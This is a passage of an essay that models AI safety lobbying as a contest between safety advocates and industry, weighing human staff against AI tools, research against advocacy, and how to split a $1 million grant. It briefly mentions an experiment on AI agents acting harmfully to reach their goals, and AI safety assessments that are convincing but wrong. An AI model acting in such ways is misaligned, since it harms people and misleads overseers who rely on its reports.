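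Events can help industry too. A clear Chinese lead in AI would strengthen the case for speed, and so might a recession or a medical breakthrough that people credited to AI. After an incident, both sides would use AI to put out explanations within hours, with safety advocates calling it proof that rules are overdue and industry blaming a careless user. People may believe whichever explanation reaches them first, so safety advocates have good reason to want independent investigators who can establish what happened.

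Even after a disaster, the details of a law can get little public attention. Kefauver had initially focused on drug prices and wanted to limit companies' patent rights so that competitors could sell cheaper versions. Congress passed the law without those provisions.

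## Deciding where human work still adds value

In the contest model so far, an hour of testimony is equivalent to an hour of drafting. A funder choosing between staff and software, or a graduate choosing a career, needs a version that separates the two kinds of work.

### Adding human work to the model

Suppose that lobbying takes AI output, A, and human work, H, and that a side's effort is:

e = (0.5·A^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

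The two 0.5s give the inputs equal weight, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one wastes much of the other, as when an airline has too few pilots to fly its aeroplanes. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) applies the formula to an office that writes reports with software and analysts. Doubling the software's efficiency raises output by 33% when ρ is −1 and by 48% when ρ is 0.8.

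In this example, safety advocates start with one unit of each input, industry starts with five of each, and decisiveness is set to 1. AI output then grows tenfold on both sides.

| | Before | After, if complements (ρ = −1) | After, if substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates' chance of winning | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Each side's effort compared with before | 1 | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
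| Human work's share of influence | 50% | 91% | 24% |
| Gain from 10% more human work | 0.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Gain from 10% more AI output | 0.7 points | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

A share of 91% means that 1% more human work adds 0.91% to a side's effort.

The odds stay the same whatever ρ is, because both sides' efforts grow in the same proportion, but ρ determines which input is scarce. If human work and AI are complements, each side soon has more analysis than its people can present in meetings, and even unlimited AI could only double its effort. Another lobbyist can then use the surplus analysis. If they are substitutes, another lobbyist adds only a little to an effort that software has already quadrupled. If ρ is exactly 0, human work's share stays at 50%, AI multiplies what every employee produces, and the value of hiring doesn't change.

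So symmetric automation can give neither side a relative edge and still nearly double the value of extra human work. It can also make staff cuts damaging. If the safety advocates halved their human work once they had the tools, their chance of winning would fall from 16.7% to 9.5% if the tools complement human work, and to 14.7% if they substitute for it.

The gains are smaller at the more realistic decisiveness of 0.5 and when existing policy is hard to change. If human and AI work are complements, 10% more human work then raises the chance of passing a new bill by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 before AI. It raises the chance of successfully defending state laws against preemption by 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 before AI.

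Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, so one task done badly spoils the whole job. If a group's analysis scores 0.6 and its access to officials scores 0.3, the product is 0.18, and raising access by 0.1 adds 0.06. If AI lifts the analysis to 0.9, the same improvement in access adds 0.09. Workers can also spend the time AI saves on their remaining tasks, like the manager in Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* who spends less time on scheduling. For these reasons, Gans and Goldfarb expect measures that add up a job's automatable tasks to overstate how many workers AI will displace.

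Nobody has measured ρ for lobbying, and evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. Steele and Cruz cite research in which freelance job postings for writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025, which looks like AI substituting for workers. They also cite a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years. There, AI seems to complement workers, but the spending averaged only $33 a month per employee, and Steele and Cruz doubt that such a small sum caused so much hiring. Using a single ρ for a whole lobbying office is also a simplification, since ρ differs from task to task.

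### Which tasks still need people

Human work still adds value most clearly in testimony. A Hawaii bill to regulate chatbots failed in one legislative session and was revived before the next. Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026) gives two reasons. President Trump had moved to stop states from regulating AI, and a lawmaker had heard from a mother about her 12-year-old daughter's disturbing relationship with a chatbot. AI could have written the mother's statement, but it couldn't have had her experience. Parliaments also want somebody to hold responsible for what a witness says. When a robot named Ai-Da gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, the chair said that it was "not a witness in its own right" and that its creator answered for its statements, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

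Human work also still adds value in building coalitions. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied joint comments on nearly 350 federal rules and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Agencies did not show the same favour to coalitions that were merely bipartisan or that businesses dominated. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) offers a possible reason, proposing that busy legislative staff save effort by judging a coalition's members instead of its claims. AI can suggest partners and draft the joint letter, but a children's charity or a police union still has to decide to sign it. If groups began to sign letters without much thought, their names would soon count for less.

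Choosing what to ask for is partly a complement to AI. AI can list a hundred possible clauses and guess who will object to each, and a longer list makes good judgement about which to pursue more valuable. The economist Robin Hanson's essay *Policy Tug-O-War* compares politics to a few ropes with a crowd pulling at each end, and advises anyone who wants to improve policy to pull a rope sideways, where few will resist. In the contest model, a demand that met a fifth of the usual opposition would have a 31% chance of passing instead of 16%. Advocates would have to quintuple their lobbying budget to get the same increase. If meeting less opposition means asking for a milder law, the milder law is the better choice if it is worth more than about 54% of the stricter one.

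Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* similarly recommends looking for proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve a goal politicians already have. Both essays offer arguments rather than data, but California's experience is at least consistent with them, since SB 53 became law without the liability provisions of the vetoed SB 1047. A model could have proposed dropping those provisions, but only the bill's supporters could decide whether doing so was worthwhile.

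People are still needed to check AI output, though perhaps not for long. An Australian group that opposes renewable energy projects used AI to help write more than 100 submissions to councils and governments, and some of them cited work that did not exist. The historian Naomi Oreskes called one use of her research "100% misleading", according to *Anti-renewables group uses AI in government inquiry submissions* (2025), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's investigation. Professional consultants make the same mistake. Deloitte gave the Australian government a $290,000 report containing an invented quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025). *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after reporters found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

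Software can already check whether a cited paper exists, and current models can do much of the harder work of judging whether the paper supports the claim. The human task that will last longest is vouching for the result by name. A staffer who has repeated a false figure from a safety group will be slow to take its calls, and a small group has few such relationships, so losing one does more harm.

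Routine briefs are the best example of AI replacing human work. In an experiment that Steele and Cruz describe, researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT to some of 453 marketers and grant writers. Those who had it wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers gained most, so being a good writer became a smaller advantage. A job at a safety group that consists mostly of summarising bills will probably disappear or change, even if the group keeps growing.

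### Moving people from research to advocacy

In 2025 the head of a US advocacy group argued that the AI safety movement had too many of its staff in research and too few in advocacy. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count leaves out government employees, most professors and everyone in technical research. It also relies on quick judgements about how to classify people, and he did not publish the list. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy on the side, the ratio was still almost three to one.

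His main argument is that researchers are support staff. Their work on AI policy has an effect only when somebody takes it to an official, so its value depends on how many people are doing that. A crew of a thousand builders can use a surveyor, but a crew of two gains more from a third builder. He also estimated that a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year, covers six policy areas and sees 500 proposals in each has about one hour a year for each proposal, and loses much of that hour to interruptions. In December 2024, he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

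The author had an interest in the conclusion, since his organisation was running out of money. His motives don't affect the arithmetic, which depends on how research and advocacy combine. The two-input formula shows how much this matters if research replaces A and advocacy replaces H. At ρ = −1 and equal weights, the best ratio before AI is one to one. If AI then makes each researcher ten times as productive and leaves advocates as they were, the best ratio is about three advocates to each researcher. At ρ = 0.5, it is one advocate to ten researchers. Someone who thinks good enough analysis persuades officials by itself should want even more researchers than there are now.

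A French think-tank director argued in 2026 for human work that complements AI, on the grounds that AI can automate research but not consensus. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle to AI safety, because companies and governments are not taking cheap precautions that everyone in the field already knows about. He wants at least one advocate, and perhaps three, for each researcher. He says at least a third of the policymakers he met in international forums had never had a basic conversation about severe risks. He also cites a count showing that, of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. He too runs an organisation that does the work he recommends.

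One weakness in the case for more advocates is that officials have little time to give them. An office that already hears from three safety groups may gain nothing from a fourth. But repeated visits can still be useful, because officials often take an idea seriously only after hearing it from several people who don't work together. And if these anecdotes are typical, many offices still haven't heard from any safety group, particularly outside Washington.

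Not every researcher would make a good advocate, and some research is harder to replace than others. The think-tank director uses one experimental paper, on AI agents that behaved harmfully to reach their goals, in all his presentations to policymakers. Without new research, advocates would soon run out of things to say. General surveys of risks and policy options look overstaffed, because a current model can write one in minutes and few officials read them. Original experiments, legal drafting for a particular bill and polling are much closer to what a lobbyist needs on the day of a meeting.

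*AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls advocacy an often neglected path. One job it describes is organising director, who recruits volunteers and builds local chapters. The job would suit someone who likes persuading strangers, but a shy person with a talent for experiments would probably do more good in a laboratory.

### Technical research as the alternative

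If lobbying by one side cancels lobbying by the other, as the symmetry argument holds, some people would rather pay for technical safety research, which no opponent undoes. For example, no super PAC campaigns against interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A better method for detecting deception in a model keeps working after an election and in countries that never pass an AI law. AI companies also have their own reasons to adopt it, since customers want models that follow instructions.

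When opposing lobbying efforts cancel out, each side's work still matters, because the other side would gain ground if that work stopped. The best argument against funding lobbyists overlooks this. If the safety advocates shifted half their lobbying budget to technical research, their chance of defending state laws would fall from 50% to 42%. If they shifted all of it, industry would face no organised opposition on preemption from the people most worried about severe risks.

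Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a race in technical research between two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and in the other, it speeds up work on making AI safe. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, includes questions that experiments can't settle. Capabilities research has many measures that simply go up or down, so it is easier to check and may be easier to automate. Safety work may then fall behind, producing techniques that would have been enough for this year's models but not for next year's. Carlsmith still thinks people should try very hard to automate alignment research. Laws are one way to restrain the building of more capable systems, and he considers such restraint extremely important because it gives safety work more time.

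Technical safety research also faces a worse resource ratio than lobbying does. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a charity that funds AI safety projects, put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety, compared with about five to one in the lobbying example. The comparison is loose, because capabilities spending isn't meant to defeat safety research and sometimes helps it. But the gap means technical researchers can fall behind even if nobody opposes them.

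Technical safety research also still needs human judgement, even when it is automated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. The mistakes left after review would be those that human reviewers are worst at noticing. Agents built from the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten reports in agreement might be little better than one. Funders of technical research therefore also have to choose between software and people. In notes on whom to fund, David Demitri Africa favours people who can build tools around AI or manage large systems of workers.

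Even a sound research result has to reach the companies that train the models. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a forum post addressed to effective altruists, objects that a company under competitive pressure may ignore an outside safeguard that takes time and effort. Companies often want safeguards that are easy to adopt, so this objection applies mainly to the demanding ones. A law requiring those would make the research more valuable, so technical research and lobbying are also complements in some cases.

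### Acting now or saving

A side that adopts better tools before its opponents has an edge until they catch up. If safety advocates had a multiplier of 2.5 while industry had none, their chance of passing a new bill would be 24% instead of 16%, and their chance of defending state laws would be 62% instead of 50%. Most of that head start is gone, though a group may still work out how to use a new model a few months before anyone else.

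A short head start matters more if the law it helps to pass lasts. Suppose the advocates win a bill during one Congress, and industry tries to repeal it in the next with the same fivefold advantage in resources. The advocates are now defending existing policy, so they have a 50% chance of keeping the law. Had they lost the first time, they would have a 16% chance of passing it on the second try. A head start that adds about 7 points to their chance in the first fight therefore leaves them 2.5 points more likely to have a law after the second, when the head start is gone. Only about a third of the gain remains, but the law would also have been in force in between. Industry can also seek lasting wins, such as a preemption law, which would be hard to repeal.

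Legislation is slow, and tools don't make legislatures move faster, which is a reason to start early. The head of the US advocacy group estimated that even a bill introduced with strong support in May 2025 wouldn't produce working rules until around October 2027. Building that support from nothing could add years.

The case for waiting comes from investment returns. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss whether donors should hold most of their money until AI labour is cheap and can replace human staff. The intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI labour would end the shortage of good people to hire. They say the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill worries that philanthropy may depend on learning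 step by step in the real world, which no amount of AI thinking can speed up.

Lobbying is hard to put off until AI improves, because a committee chair's trust takes years to earn and votes won't be delayed until better software arrives. Investing the money in the meantime doesn't help much, because many industry opponents own AI companies and their budgets would grow too. Other safety donors also hold AI shares, so a donor who waits could end up contributing a smaller part of the total. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an earlier modeling paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concluded that the AI safety community should probably be spending more now.

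It makes sense to save some of the money budgeted for tools. A group that signs a five-year software contract in 2026 will still be paying 2026 prices for an outdated model in 2028. It should buy tools by the month and sign longer contracts with people.

### Splitting a million dollars

Suppose a funder has $1 million to give to a safety coalition, to technical research or to both. The coalition spends $9 million a year on staff and $1 million on AI tools, and its opponents spend five times as much on each. All the dollar figures are invented. Both sides have already had the tenfold growth in AI output, and decisiveness is 0.5. The table shows how many percentage points the grant adds to the chance of winning one fight.

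| Use of the $1 million | New bill, complements | New bill, substitutes | Defending state laws, complements | Defending state laws, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on tools | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| All on staff | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| $900,000 on staff, $100,000 on tools | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Splitting the money between staff and tools in the coalition's existing proportions is the safest choice. It raises both inputs by 10%, so effort rises by 10% whatever ρ is. Putting everything into tools looks far better if AI can replace staff, but industry could double its own tools within weeks, erasing the gain. Matching the extra staff would also cost industry about $5 million, but hiring forty people whom legislators trust takes much longer.

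To compare this with technical research, the funder has to estimate what passing a law is worth. Suppose a new bill would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point if it passed. The mixed grant makes the bill 0.7 points more likely to pass, so it lowers the risk by about 0.007 points. Suppose also that technical safety research costs $200 million a year and that a year of it lowers the risk by one point. An average million dollars of research then lowers the risk by 0.005 points, and the next million probably lowers it by somewhat less.

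On these guesses, lobbying for a new bill is slightly ahead, and defending state laws, at about 0.012 points, is more than twice as good as research. The lead on the new bill is too small to trust. These changes would alter the answer:

| If instead | Then |
|---|---|
| The new law lowers the risk by less than about 0.75 points | Technical research is better than lobbying for it |
| Decisiveness is 0.25 | The grant adds 0.4 points to a new bill's chance, and research is better |
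| The coalition already has $40 million and industry $200 million | The grant adds under 0.2 points, and research is better |
| Industry answers the grant with $5 million it would not otherwise have spent | The grant gains nothing, and research is better |
| Companies adopt only half of the useful research | Research is worth half as much, and lobbying is clearly better |

The extra $5 million of industry spending in the fourth line should count against the grant only if the grant provokes it. If industry was going to spend that money anyway, the grant keeps the chance of passing the bill from falling to 15.8% and is worth about as much as before.

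A funder facing an active fight over preemption should therefore give the coalition $900,000 for staff and $100,000 for tools. If the only prospect is a new bill, the choice is close and depends on who is available. The coalition is the better choice if it has an experienced lobbyist ready to start, but if it would need a year to find one, the money should go to a good research team. A funder who can't judge the lobbyist or the research team could still spend $100,000 on tools and split the rest equally between lobbyists and researchers. That gives up little on average and avoids putting everything into the worse option.

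Whether the bill passes is poor evidence of whether the decision was right. A bill with a 17% chance usually fails, and the grant would have changed the outcome less than one time in a hundred. Even campaigners who get what they want often don't know why. *joshcmorrison's quick takes* describes a campaign to press the World Health Organization for an approval that joshcmorrison expected in January at the earliest. It came a few days before Christmas, and he could not tell whether his campaign had made any difference.

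Earlier signs are more useful. If the new staff have met with few new offices after six months, officials have no time for more meetings and more hiring won't help. If offices start accepting written briefs from groups they have never met, and changing amendments because of them, AI is replacing more of the human work than expected and the funder should spend the next grant on more tools. An industry fundraising appeal that mentions the coalition's new money would suggest that the industry is responding to the grant. The funder should also ask within a year whether any company or government body has used the research results.

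The coalition could also run a small experiment with 40 state legislators who have no position on a bill. A lobbyist would visit 20 of them, chosen at random, and the other 20 would get only the written brief. If five more legislators in the visited group than in the other sponsored the bill, that would be fair evidence that human lobbyists still matter. Finding no difference among 40 legislators would prove little, but repeating the test in a second state would take just some train tickets and a few weeks of one lobbyist's time.
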